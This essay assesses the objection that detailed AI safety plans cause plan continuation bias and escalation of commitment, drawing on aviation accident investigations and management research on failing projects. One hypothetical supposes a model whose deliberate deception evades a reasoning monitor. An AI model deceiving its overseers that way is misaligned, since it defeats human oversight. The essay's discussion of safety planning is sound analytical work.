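# Plan continuation bias and escalation of commitment as an objection to detailed AI safety plans

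## The objection and its premises

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to stick with a plan despite cues that it should change. The term comes from aviation, where it describes crews who keep heading for a runway they should no longer be trying to reach. Management researchers study a similar but slower pattern, escalation of commitment, in which companies and governments keep funding a project after learning that it is going badly. Both lines of research are relevant to AI safety. Some people who expect superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, have begun to write step-by-step plans for getting the world through its development safely. If a detailed plan makes its owners slower to see that it is failing, they may be better off without one.

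AI safety researchers have already seen the basis for one plan weaken. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs what its author took to be the field's plan in the middle of 2024. Safety advocates would gain time, chiefly through voluntary conditional commitments, in which a company promises to hold back a dangerous model until it has the matching safeguards. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to get useful work out of AI systems strong enough to double or triple research output but not yet too powerful to handle. That work would then go into technical and political solutions for later systems. The author says the first step assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near term, but that there might be enough political will for commitments that allowed a pause once things became truly dangerous.

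By April 2026 the author, who had helped write an early blog post setting out such commitments, thought they were unlikely to hold. The second part of *Have we already lost?* gives the reasons. After the AI company Anthropic published a policy of this kind, many of the developers that followed wrote looser ones, often with no mention of ending a deployment, and Anthropic then loosened its own. AI progress also matched the faster forecasts, which is bad for a plan whose first step is to buy time.

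The sketch of that plan does not specify what result should have led people to give up the time-buying step. It does include a fallback that few people liked, which was to win the AI race by enough months to use the lead for safety work. Safety researchers have since concentrated in Anthropic. That could be a sensible move to the fallback, or a larger commitment to a plan that had gone wrong. The author does not quite decide, saying that the concentration is not clearly bad in itself but would be if profit or status were distorting the company's thinking.

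The episode is weak evidence for or against detailed plans. An insider noticed the failed assumption and said so in public. But the plan was informal, the author rebuilt it from memory, and one commenter objected that it had belonged to only one circle of researchers. Nobody had published a long version and spent a year defending it, which, according to the objection, would have slowed the change of mind.

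### Three terms for staying too long

Vertical (2025), a helicopter magazine, gives a typical example of plan continuation bias. A tired crew is on final approach after a long shift. The weather is much worse than forecast and the co-pilot has begun to worry, but the crew has briefed the landing and the passengers expect to arrive on time. Going around would use fuel and create paperwork, so they continue. According to AVweb's *FAAST Seminar Targets Psychological Vulnerabilities Of CFIT Victims*, pilots do this despite readily available information to the contrary, and the bias gets stronger as they near the end of the task. *CFIT and Plan Continuation Bias* (2022), a notice from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists the bias as a possibly significant factor in controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), an accident in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

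Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a chosen course of action after negative feedback about it. It differs from plan continuation bias in how much of the bad news people have already taken in. A flight crew on approach may never have registered the weather as a reason to turn back, whereas a board that escalates has already seen the bad report.

The sunk cost effect, in which people let money or effort they cannot recover influence their decision whether to continue, is one of several causes of escalation. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) describe many determinants and several rival theories in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a statistical review of the escalation literature. Some of those causes have little to do with money. In *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, Sleesman mentions managers who are afraid to contradict a chief executive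 and founders for whom the firm has become part of their identity.

An example shows how the terms differ. Suppose a company's safety plan relies on reading a model's written reasoning to catch deception. Over some months the reasoning gets harder to follow, and the team shows plan continuation bias by dismissing each odd transcript as noise. An audit then reports that the monitoring misses deliberate deception, and management escalates its commitment by doubling the monitoring budget. The sunk cost effect is at work if managers do this to avoid wasting three years of engineering, but not if they do it only because nobody wants to give the founder the bad news.

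Doubling the budget might also be the right decision. All three terms presuppose that the evidence favoured a change, and the people who apply them usually know the outcome.

The transcripts and the audit are both disconfirming signals, meaning evidence that one of the plan's assumptions is false. A scheduled review may be all a team needs if it overlooked such a signal, but a team that saw the signal and continued anyway will probably decide to continue at the review too.

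### What counts as a detailed plan

A detailed safety plan here means a written document that sets out the steps people should take to get through the development of superintelligence safely, the order of those steps and the assumptions behind them. The fullest public example is *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a year-by-year account to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on implementation. These documents can make quite specific assumptions. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which deals with a less favourable scenario, assumes that a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months, which would be obviously false if the lead shrank to a week.

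Evidence can contradict much less in a general statement of intent than in a detailed plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), part of an assessment of AI developers, found no public quantitative safety plan at OpenAI and no explicit strategy at Google DeepMind for ensuring control or alignment. It records OpenAI's stated goal that the benefits of advanced AI be "widely and fairly shared". Almost any course of action is compatible with that goal, so no event could show that a company had stuck to it for too long.

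Many documents lie in between. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of AI capability to required safeguards. It sets conditions for continuing but does not lay out every step. Google DeepMind has also published a technical approach to safety that lists its assumptions. Albanie goes through them one by one in the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (AXRP, 2025), beginning with the assumption that the current paradigm of AI development continues in the near term. The objection is presumably stronger the more steps and assumptions a document commits its owners to.

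### The argument

Put as an argument, the objection runs:

1. Writing a detailed plan makes its owners persist with it longer and miss disconfirming signals.
2. In the development of superintelligence, misplaced persistence is very costly.
3. No cheap provision in the plan removes the effect.
4. So people should not write detailed safety plans for superintelligence, or should not write them yet.

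The premises come from research on organisations, and no critic of AI plans seems to have combined them in print. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, came closest in his criticism of Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as disliking "a big ex ante 'plan'" because it fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. He prefers the way governments draft strategies, with plenty of options left open. His complaint is about what such a plan contains, and it would stand even if the plan's owners were fully alert. The team behind Plan A replied that their proposal gives people ten more years to experiment. That is a fair reply to Krier, but it would not answer the argument above, since people can run experiments for ten years and misread the results. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* says roughly the same, that the people in charge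 can explain away the evidence when it appears, but does not blame this on the writing of the plan.

To test whether writing a detailed plan causes persistence, researchers would have to expose two groups to the same change in circumstances, one with a detailed written plan and one without, and record when each group noticed the change and when it changed course. Accident reports alone cannot provide this comparison, because the crews that turned back had flight plans too. Studies of failing projects cannot provide it either if they do not vary how much people wrote down. *The Effects Of Leadership Change On Team Escalation Of Commitment* (2018) warns in its abstract that teams may become too attached to their plans, but its two studies tested the hypothesis that a new leader loosens that attachment.

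Detail might even make failure easier to notice. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay by admirers of the plan who think it incomplete, observes that most proposals in this field are abstract, which makes their failure modes hard to test on paper. A year-by-year account exposes them. If the same is true once events begin to unfold, the first premise would be wrong that people miss the signals of failure, even if it were right that they persist with the plan.

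No laboratory study can settle how much harm misplaced persistence would do, because that depends on how far people could undo a mistake with superintelligence and on how much harm the opposite mistake would do. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares expects honest research under Plan A to show that people should back off from building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he thinks they would probably continue anyway. On that view, people could lose everything by persisting. Yet Soares does not regard an attempt at Plan A as completely fatal, because the warning signs might lead world leaders to shut development down.

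It also matters which part of a plan people cling to. Staying too long with a pause delays the benefits of AI, while staying with a scheduled handover of power to AI systems after the evidence has turned against it could be irreversible. A company's safety plan is also distinct from its programme to develop more capable AI. A company that gives up the plan but keeps the programme has de-escalated, in that it has reduced its commitment to a failing course, but it may have made everyone less safe.

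The claim that no easily added provision helps can be tested directly. Two obvious candidates are a review clause and an abandonment condition. A review clause requires the plan's owners to re-examine it at a set time or after a set event, with the outcome left open. An abandonment condition is an observable result, named in advance, that would require them to drop all or part of the plan. Practitioners already recommend similar measures. AVweb advises pilots to make periodic "how-goes-it?" assessments in flight, and Sleesman suggests setting specific goals before a project starts, as a later benchmark. Relevant evidence would show whether people who adopt such provisions change course sooner, and whether organisations honour them when doing so is painful.

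Some participants in the AI debate openly doubt the second point. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that both sides of the argument over slowing AI agree on triggers beforehand, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Mowshowitz liked the idea in theory but asked who would make the agreement and why anyone should expect the parties to keep it, given how many supposed red lines people have already crossed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) makes a looser recommendation, that a government-led project keep the flexibility to pivot away from rapid development if evidence suggests that it cannot be done safely. Under such a provision, someone must first decide how much evidence is enough, and that may well be the people running the project.

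The argument depends on the word "cheap" more than it may seem to. Replacing a project's leadership might work, but it would not be cheap. If misplaced persistence does as much harm as the second premise claims, such a remedy could easily be worthwhile. The third premise could then be true without giving anyone a reason to stop writing plans.

The premises also don't establish the conclusion, because none of them accounts for the benefits of detailed plans. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* compares Plan A with the plans for the Normandy invasion, whose planners knew that events would diverge from the plans but could not have hoped to coordinate so large an effort without any. So the objection holds only if the harm from persistence exceeds the benefits of whatever coordination and preparation a detailed plan provides. The milder version, that people should not write such plans yet, holds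 only if waiting will improve their knowledge faster than it uses up the time left to prepare.

### The separate complaint about precision

Krier also holds that the level of detail in a scenario can create a false sense of coherence. This objection is easily confused with the one about escalation of commitment, but it concerns whether a detailed plan implies more knowledge than anyone has. It can be checked by comparing the plan's claims with the information available when they were written. A plan could pass that check, with honest ranges and odds throughout, and its owners might still cling to it after the odds had shifted. Someone who published a far too exact timetable but dropped it at the first contrary sign would be guilty only of false precision.

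The remedies can conflict. According to Mowshowitz, Richard Ngo, who helped critique Plan A while the team was writing it, recommended removing all the dates so that readers would attend to the details instead of fixating on 2040. This would also partly answer the complaint about precision. But without dates, the plan's owners could not tell whether it was behind schedule, which is one of the clearest signs that a plan is going wrong.

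## Why flight crews press on: the accident evidence

Accident investigators have documented plan continuation bias in detail, and their files leave little doubt that crews sometimes press on when they should turn back. The files contain less evidence about why crews do this, and almost none about whether a more detailed plan makes the bias worse.

### Flight 1420

American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas/Fort Worth for Little Rock, Arkansas, at about 10:40 pm on 1 June 1999, more than two hours late. It carried 139 passengers and a crew of six, according to *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-82* records that the pilots received advisories of severe thunderstorms along the route before takeoff, and that they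 did not discuss delaying the landing or diverting.

In *Human Error or System Error*, Dismukes (2009), who was NASA's chief scientist for aerospace human factors, describes almost minute by minute what the crew learned after that. At 10:54 the airline's dispatcher told them that there were storms to the left and right but that Little Rock was clear, and suggested they hurry. On the aircraft's radar the storm cells seemed to be about 15 miles from the airport, so the pilots thought they had time to land. Airline crews routinely weave between storm cells, and hold or divert if they have to.

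At 11:39 the controller reported a shift in the wind. Thirteen seconds later he read out a wind-shear alert, a warning of abrupt changes in wind near the ground, with wind directions and speeds for three parts of the airfield. Dismukes counts nine pieces of information in the alert, more than most people can hold in mind. The crew asked to land on runway 4R instead of 22L because it was better aligned with the wind. While they flew round to it, the aircraft's radar antenna pointed away from the airport for seven minutes.

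The crew tried to fly the new approach quickly and by sight to beat the storm. At 11:44 they lost sight of the airport and asked for an instrument approach, which took them deeper into the storm. They also asked the controller to keep the approach tight, which left them less time. At 11:47 he gave the wind as 350 degrees at 30 knots, gusting to 45. Runway 4R points to roughly 40 degrees, so much of that wind would have blown across it. The first officer read the wind back as 030 at 45, which would have been nearly a headwind and within the airline's crosswind limit. The controller did not catch the mistake. AINonline (2008), a trade news site, reports that the real crosswind was over the limit.

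The pilots discussed whether they could legally land in that wind, but never whether they should continue the approach.

By then the pilots had very little attention to spare, and both had been awake for 16 hours. While lowering the landing gear, the first officer forgot to arm the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings at touchdown and press the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. The captain lost sight of the runway in heavy rain and saw it again just above the height at which he would have had to climb away. *Pressing the Approach* (Berman and Dismukes, 2007) begins with this moment. The full article, published in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, adds that the first officer thought about telling the captain to go around, that is, to abandon the landing and climb. If he said it, he said it too softly to be heard. The aircraft touched down at 11:50:20, ran off the end of the runway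 and hit a lighting structure 24 seconds later. Eleven people died, including the captain.

Dismukes rightly calls this a striking example of plan continuation bias, though the crew was quite flexible about most of the plan. They changed runways, then switched from a visual approach to an instrument one. They kept only the aim of landing at Little Rock that night.

Pressing on was only one cause of the crash. According to American Airlines' statement on the findings, published by Breaking Travel News as *American Airlines Response To NTSB Conclusions In Flight 1420 Accident*, the NTSB judged the undeployed spoilers to be the most important single reason the crew could not stop on the runway. The rushed approach probably contributed to that omission. Still, another crew might have made all the same choices, remembered the spoilers and stopped in time, and few people would have heard of the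 flight.

Investigators can infer only so much from silence in the cockpit. *Group Chairman's Factual Report* (Reitan, 1999), which accompanies the transcript of the voice recording, warns against drawing conclusions from the transcript alone. For example, the transcript does not show that the first officer thought about going around.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) is the source of the most quoted figures. It covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The board identified 302 errors of nine types. One type, the tactical decision error, covers poor decisions in general, including failing to change a course of action after a signal to do so. The board found 51 of these errors, in 25 of the 37 accidents.

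Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, re-examined those cases and found a common pattern of crews continuing with their original plan when conditions suggested that another course would be more prudent. Later research put such "plan continuation errors" at about three-quarters of the 51 tactical decision errors. That is about 38 errors, or roughly one in eight of the 302 errors overall, but people often quote the 75% as a share of all accidents or of all pilot error. The NTSB selected all 37 accidents because the crew was partly at fault, so the figure can't be extended to air accidents in general.

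The NTSB's own count of the most familiar case is smaller. In ten accidents, it found 16 occasions on which a captain who was flying the aircraft failed to go around. Other crew members failed to challenge 28 of the 51 tactical errors. The board suggests that a failure to act is hard to challenge because there may be no clear moment to speak up. A first officer can assume that the captain is about to correct the problem.

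Berman and Dismukes drew on a NASA study of 19 more recent airline accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation article reports that plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine of them, and cites an earlier task force that found "press-on-itis" in 42% of the accidents and incidents it reviewed. These numbers don't strictly confirm one another, because one is based on errors, another on accidents, and the last on both accidents and lesser incidents. Each also depends on someone's judgement that the crew should have changed its plan.

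Sometimes that judgement is easy. In March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 approached Burbank, California, much too high and fast. A thousand feet above the runway, it was more than 50 knots over its target speed and descending at over three times the desired rate. A warning system repeatedly called out "PULL UP". The first officer saw that the approach was outside the limits but kept quiet because the captain was clearly doing all he could to correct it. The aircraft landed at 182 knots, went through a fence and across a street, and stopped near a service station. The captain later said he had had no idea it was going so fast. By his account, then, he hadn't weighed the speed and decided to accept it, and even a loud, repeated warning hadn't made him aware of it.

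### Explanations for pressing on

The crew of Flight 1420 had no such obvious cue until late in the approach. They had to judge the storm from the view through the windscreen, an intermittently useful radar, recorded airport information and a series of wind reports. Orasanu and Martin think such gradual, ambiguous cues are one reason crews continue. Conditions worsen a little at a time, and the crew's understanding of them lags behind. Diverting also has downsides, which are harder for a pilot to justify when the evidence is unclear. Expectation makes this worse, because people who think they know what is happening are less likely to notice signs that they are wrong.

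Workload is another reason crews press on. Continuing a difficult approach creates more work, which uses up the attention the crew would need to consider whether to continue. Dismukes describes a catch-22 in which crews are least able to think strategically when they most need to. In his account, crews don't have to be stubborn or attached to anything to carry on with the original plan; they do so by default as they deal with each event as it comes.

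Workload also makes it harder to test the claim, repeated in AVweb's advice to pilots, that the bias strengthens near the end of a task. An airline crew approaching the runway is close to its goal, but also very busy and short of time. Researchers cannot separate these effects using accident reports, so they need other evidence to show whether closeness to the goal strengthens the bias by itself.

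Organisational pressure has slightly better support. In the NTSB review, 55% of the 31 accident flights with known schedule status were running late, compared with 17 to 35% in an illustrative sample of ordinary flights. The review makes few such comparisons between accident flights and ordinary ones. The difference may arise because crews cut corners to make up time, or because bad weather both delays flights and makes them dangerous.

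Crews can be under pressure even when nobody directly orders them to hurry. Berman and Dismukes argue in the Flight Safety Foundation article that when airlines phrase their procedures as strong suggestions, pilots may give schedule and cost too much weight without realising it. A crew that deviates from a procedure usually lands safely, so it comes to see the procedure as stricter than necessary. People also tend to accept a tiny chance of disaster to avoid a certain nuisance, such as a go-around.

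A detailed plan could plausibly contribute to one of these causes, since describing what should happen next might strengthen the expectations that lead people to overlook contrary signs. The accident studies don't show whether detailed plans have this effect, or whether it would outweigh any help that detail gives people in noticing failure.

### Pilots in the simulator

Experiments can at least record the pilots who turn back. In *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, Wiegmann and Goh (2000) put 32 pilots from a university training programme through a simulated solo flight of about an hour. None was qualified to fly on instruments alone, so they needed to see where they were going. After about 45 minutes the visibility dropped to two miles, below the legal minimum for such a flight, and the pilots had five minutes to decide whether to continue. Twenty-two continued and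 ten diverted.

Pilots who diverted judged the visibility correctly on average, while those who continued overestimated it by 1.4 nautical miles. The pilots who continued also rated their own skill more highly, although the two groups had similar experience. Misjudged visibility was the best predictor of whether a pilot would continue. Combined with pilots' ratings of their skill and of how often they took risks, it classified 87% of them correctly, compared with 69% for guessing that everyone would continue.

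The result suggests that many of these pilots thought the weather was better than it was and didn't realize it was illegal to fly in. But the pilots estimated the visibility after the simulation had ended, so some may have remembered the view as clearer because they had decided to continue. The five-minute limit also meant that a pilot who would have turned back in the sixth minute counted as having pressed on.

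The study did not vary how far pilots had flown before meeting the weather, so it could not test for a sunk cost effect. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) varied this in a simulation, reported in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, in which some pilots met bad weather early in a cross-country flight and others met it late. If pilots press on to avoid wasting the time they have invested, the late group should have flown further into the weather. Instead, the early group flew further and was more optimistic about the conditions. The researchers concluded that poor situation assessment and inexperience explained the behaviour better than a growing willingness to take risks as the flight went on.

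That is evidence against sunk cost as the main cause, at least in light aircraft. In a later simulator experiment, pilots given a financial incentive pressed on longer than the others when they met bad weather early, which the sunk cost explanation also doesn't predict. However, in a separate set of flight scenarios, pilots who had already flown further were more inclined to continue, at least in a scenario that involved flying low beneath cloud along a coast. Those who continued were also more tolerant of risk. Both explanations are probably true of some pilots, but the evidence for misreading the weather is stronger.

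These findings cannot be applied directly to real flights. Udo-Imeh, in *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making*, notes that nearly all the work on experience and weather accidents relies on simulators, and that extrapolating from them is risky. A student in a simulator has no passengers and will not die if he is wrong. Wiegmann and Goh found no difference between their two groups in the importance of social pressure, but they admit that the pressures they asked about, such as returning an aircraft in time for the next customer, hardly existed in the experiment.

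### From the accidents to the objection

Accident samples leave out the crews who pressed on and landed safely. Orasanu and Martin concede in a note that they cannot know how many there were. The NTSB also says its method did not let it compare successful flights with unsuccessful ones. If most crews would have continued in the same conditions, continuing explains little about why the accident crews crashed.

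Dismukes offers some evidence on how common the behaviour is. A radar study at MIT found that airliners often fly through thunderstorms on approach, which makes the decisions on Flight 1420 look fairly ordinary. Another analysis, of recorded flight data from 16,000 airline approaches, found that in 1% of them (about 160) the aircraft arrived too high or too fast and landed from an unstable approach anyway, presumably without an accident. If crews land from unstable approaches that rarely, and the same behaviour keeps turning up in accidents, then it is probably dangerous. Airlines therefore have good reason to set rules for breaking off such approaches, but this doesn't show that the crews continued because they had a plan.

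Hindsight is harder to remove, because once investigators know that a storm reached the runway first, every wind report looks like a warning. The NTSB considered recording whether each situation had given the crew cues to change its plan, but dropped the variable because it had no objective way to measure it. This is a serious problem for any count of plan continuation errors, since the definition depends on such cues. Orasanu and Martin propose tracing the same cues through incident reports, which include flights that did not end in disaster. This would help, although pilots have little reason to report a flight on which nothing went wrong.

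Berman and Dismukes try to avoid hindsight by asking what other pilots would have done with only the information available at the time. They conclude that almost all experienced pilots would have been vulnerable to similar errors. This is a useful corrective to blaming the crew, but it is a judgement, because they did not have other crews fly the same approaches.

None of these studies compares people who have a detailed plan with people who don't, which is the comparison the objection's first premise needs. Wiegmann and Goh gave all their pilots a map and a flight plan. The "plan" in plan continuation bias is usually just an intention to land, and Flight 1420's crew kept that intention while repeatedly changing the details. The nearest counterpart to that intention in AI is probably a company's aim of building superintelligence, which would exist even if nobody had written down how to do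 it safely.

Berman and Dismukes, who have studied these accidents, don't recommend planning less, either. In their Flight Safety Foundation article, they advise crews to state the threat, how they would recognise it and their initial plan for dealing with it. Crews should then ask what happens if their assumptions are wrong, and whether they would find out in time. The article reports no trial of this advice, but following it on Flight 1420 would have meant more planning before the descent, including deciding what to do if the storm reached Little Rock first.

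## Why organisations keep funding failing projects

A company usually has months to notice that a project is failing, while a flight crew may have only minutes to notice that the weather has changed. The company also has accountants to report how far over budget it is, and may still carry on. In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company set out to build a nuclear power station for about $70 million. It eventually spent more than $6 billion on a plant that never went into commercial operation. Many of the student pilots who flew on into bad weather had apparently misjudged it, but misjudgement can hardly be the whole explanation for the company's decision to continue, because it could see from its bills how much it was spending.

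### Staw's experiment

Much of the research on escalation goes back to a single role-playing exercise. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a senior financial executive at a company whose income was falling. The directors had decided to put an extra $10 million into one of two product lines, consumer or industrial. Some students looked at the figures and chose the product line themselves, while others read that someone else had already chosen it.

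The exercise then jumped forward five years. Some students saw that the chosen line had begun to make a profit while the other was still losing money, and others saw the reverse. All the students now had $20 million to divide between the two lines. Staw measured how much they gave to the line that had received the first $10 million.

*Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) summarises research on escalation as finding that, after bad news, managers put more new money into an investment if they, and not a colleague, had made the original decision. In an experiment with students, those who had picked a business line themselves and then watched it fail gave it more money than any other group did. Who made the earlier choice is not evidence of either line's prospects, so a forward-looking investor would ignore it.

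The evidence of bias is that people looking at the same figures gave different amounts depending on whose idea the investment had been. The exercise contains too little information to work out how much a sensible executive would have given the failing line, and a struggling business might benefit more from extra money than a healthy one.

### Attempts to repeat it

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), gave a Polish translation of Staw's task to 425 people and kept 365 after removing those who had finished suspiciously fast or slowly. Participants put more money into whichever line was doing well. Having chosen the line themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination of having chosen it and seeing it fail (p = 0.70). The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's and gave the study an 80% chance of detecting even a fairly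 small effect. The null results were not due to participants losing attention and splitting the money evenly, since only 40 split it that way.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986) tested people whose chosen investment had failed, the condition that should produce escalation. These participants either cut its funding or gave the two divisions similar amounts. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the failed Polish replication and a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw. According to Białek and colleagues, earlier researchers had found the effect in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing task, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

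Escalation may not require responsibility. In a sample of 257 undergraduates, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) found that responsibility and bad results each contributed to escalation, but that escalation could occur without them.

So responsibility probably increases escalation in some settings, but Staw's result doesn't establish a general rule about managers. The failed replications are also only weak evidence that real organisations avoid escalation, because participants dividing imaginary money don't risk losing their jobs or having to dismiss staff.

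Researchers have proposed many theories about why people escalate. Sleesman and colleagues undertook their 2012 review partly because, after more than 35 years of research, hardly anyone had compared the theories systematically. The differences matter in practice because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

### Self-justification

The explanation most closely associated with Staw's experiment is that people want to show themselves and others that they chose well. Stopping would mean admitting a mistake, so they spend more money to give the original decision another chance to look right. On this account, escalation begins when someone is responsible for a choice that turns out badly, and giving the next decision to somebody else should weaken the escalation.

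Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, in *Preference-based escalation*, suggest that a difference in preferences alone could produce Staw's result. People who choose an investment usually prefer it, whereas people who inherit someone else's choice include some who like it and some who don't.

Suppose that after bad news, every student who likes the consumer products line gives it $12 million, and every student who dislikes it gives $8 million. The students who chose the line all like it, so they give $12 million on average. If only half of the students who inherited the choice like it, they give $10 million on average. The two groups differ by $2 million even though nobody is trying to justify an earlier choice.

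If self-justification keeps a manager funding a failing project, replacing them with almost any newcomer will work. But if the cause is preference, a successor who would have made the same choice will be just as reluctant to stop, and companies often appoint successors from inside the project.

Evidence from actual business decisions is scarcer. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined commercial lending and found that changing the decision maker and monitoring more closely each reduced escalation. This is encouraging for anyone running a large project, but it fits both explanations, since a new lender has no past decision to defend and may never have liked the borrower.

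### Losses and waste

A second explanation comes from prospect theory, a standard psychological account of choice under risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and they will often gamble to avoid a certain loss, even when they don't feel guilty about it.

Suppose a manager has spent $60 million on a failing project, and another $10 million would buy a 10% chance of earning $70 million, which would recover everything spent. This is a bad bet, because the $10 million returns only $7 million on average. But it is also the only way to break even, so a manager who thinks of the $60 million as a loss still to be recovered may take it. If the bet fails, stopping means accepting a loss of $70 million, which makes the next gamble even more tempting.

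*The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes this cycle. People can often recoup a loss by committing more to the same course, so one loss leads to a larger stake. The cycle starts when people judge their position against a past reference point. A company could weaken this effect by writing off the $60 million before anyone discusses the next $10 million, and by asking what else the $10 million could buy.

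People also dislike waste, which is a slightly different motive. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a better one. Although swapping was clearly the right choice, 23% kept the lottery they had earned. The endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they already own, accounted for only about a third of this. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three older studies of waste avoidance and reproduced the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

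Other experiments have found no sunk cost effect, or the opposite of one. Białek and colleagues cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed the usual sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios but not in a behavioural task. When they made actual choices in that task, earlier investment made them less inclined to continue. One possible reason is that people keep a mental budget for a project and quit when they have used it up. Whatever the reason, people's answers about an imaginary company's money are poor evidence of how they would spend their own.

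### Closeness to completion

People may also escalate because they dislike abandoning a project that is nearly finished. This motive is hard to separate from the sunk cost effect, since a project usually gets closer to completion as the company spends more on it. An experiment that varies only the amount spent may be measuring the wish to finish.

Finishing a failing project is also often sensible. If a company has spent $90 million and needs another $10 million to complete a product that will bring in $15 million, it should pay. The project as a whole will lose $85 million, and critics will call it a fiasco, but stopping would lose $90 million.

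Organisations can overspend on a project by repeatedly underestimating the remaining work. Suppose finishing a project would bring in $15 million, and its managers say each year that $10 million more will finish it. Each decision to continue looks right at the time, but after three years they have spent $30 million. They keep going because the end always seems close. Comparing the project's past estimates of the remaining work with what the work actually cost would make them less inclined to continue, especially if someone outside the project did the comparison.

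In the simulator, pilots who met bad weather early pressed on further than those who met it late, which is a reason to doubt that people simply become more determined as they near the end. But this may not apply to research projects, because a pilot can see how far away the airport is, while a project's managers may be guessing how close they are to finishing.

### Reputation and careers

Managers who privately think a project is hopeless may still have good reasons to support it. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people, which found that escalation makes decision makers look trustworthy. Observers entrusted those who had escalated with 29% more money than those who had not. Their trust was reasonable, because people who had escalated later returned 15% more money than those who had backed out.

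Employees, investors and partners want to know whether a manager will stand by a commitment, and abandoning a project can look like evidence that the manager won't. A manager who ends a project may therefore damage their reputation even when ending it is right.

Being watched may be enough to make people persist with a failing project. In the preprint *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, participants persisted more when they believed a partner could see their decisions. The researchers had not predicted this, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. If the effect is real, private ballots on whether to continue might help, as would a record of promoting people who had stopped the right projects. Urging managers to be rational would help less, since they may already be acting rationally in their own interests.

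Closer supervision can make escalation worse. Monitoring reduced escalation overall in the lending study, but McNamara and colleagues also found what they call "intervention avoidance". When faced with intervention by the bank, some lenders resisted downgrading the risk ratings of borrowers in trouble and increased their commitment to them. People have a reason not to record bad news if doing so brings closer supervision.

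### Inertia and rivals

After a few years, a large project has its own staff, suppliers and budget. Everyone involved may know that it is going badly, and feel no attachment to the original idea, but still have a reason not to propose ending it. If it ended, the engineers would need new jobs and the finance director would have to announce a write-off.

This inertia grows with the number of people who would have to rearrange their work. A company can reduce it by guaranteeing staff other posts and by negotiating contracts that are cheap to leave. Both measures cost money, and they are much easier to arrange before the project is in trouble. Hour-long laboratory experiments can't reproduce this inertia, which is another reason not to be too reassured by failed replications.

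New managers may also feel bound by the effort their predecessors put in. In the same preprint, participants also persisted more when a partner had invested effort. If so, the case for replacing managers is weaker, though a short task with a partner is very different from taking over a division.

If a competitor is still funding the same technology, a manager can also argue for continuing because the competitor's experts must see some promise in it. This is reasonable if the competitor has run its own tests. But the competitor may be continuing for the same reason, in which case each company is treating the other's failure to stop as evidence of promise. Knowing what the competitor has learned would help, although companies rarely publish that. Managers may also continue because they fear losing the market to the competitor, and better information about the technology would not necessarily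 remove that fear.

### When carrying on is right

Managers have to decide whether to continue a project before its failure is obvious, using unreliable evidence, and they can also go wrong by quitting too soon. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish persisting with a failing project from abandoning a promising one. They found that the two kinds of past mistake affected managers' later escalation differently. Most of the older experiments concern only persisting with a failing project.

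Continuing after bad news can be correct, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a project will cost $50 million to finish, and will earn $100 million if its technology works and nothing if it doesn't. Of 1,000 projects like this one, 700 would work. The company runs an early test, which a working technology fails 30% of the time and a flawed one fails 80% of the time, and the project fails the test.

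Of the 1,000 projects, 210 working ones and 240 flawed ones would have failed that test. The chance that this one works has therefore dropped from 70% to 210 in 450, or about 47%. Paying $50 million for a 47% chance of $100 million loses about $3 million on average, so the company should not simply press on.

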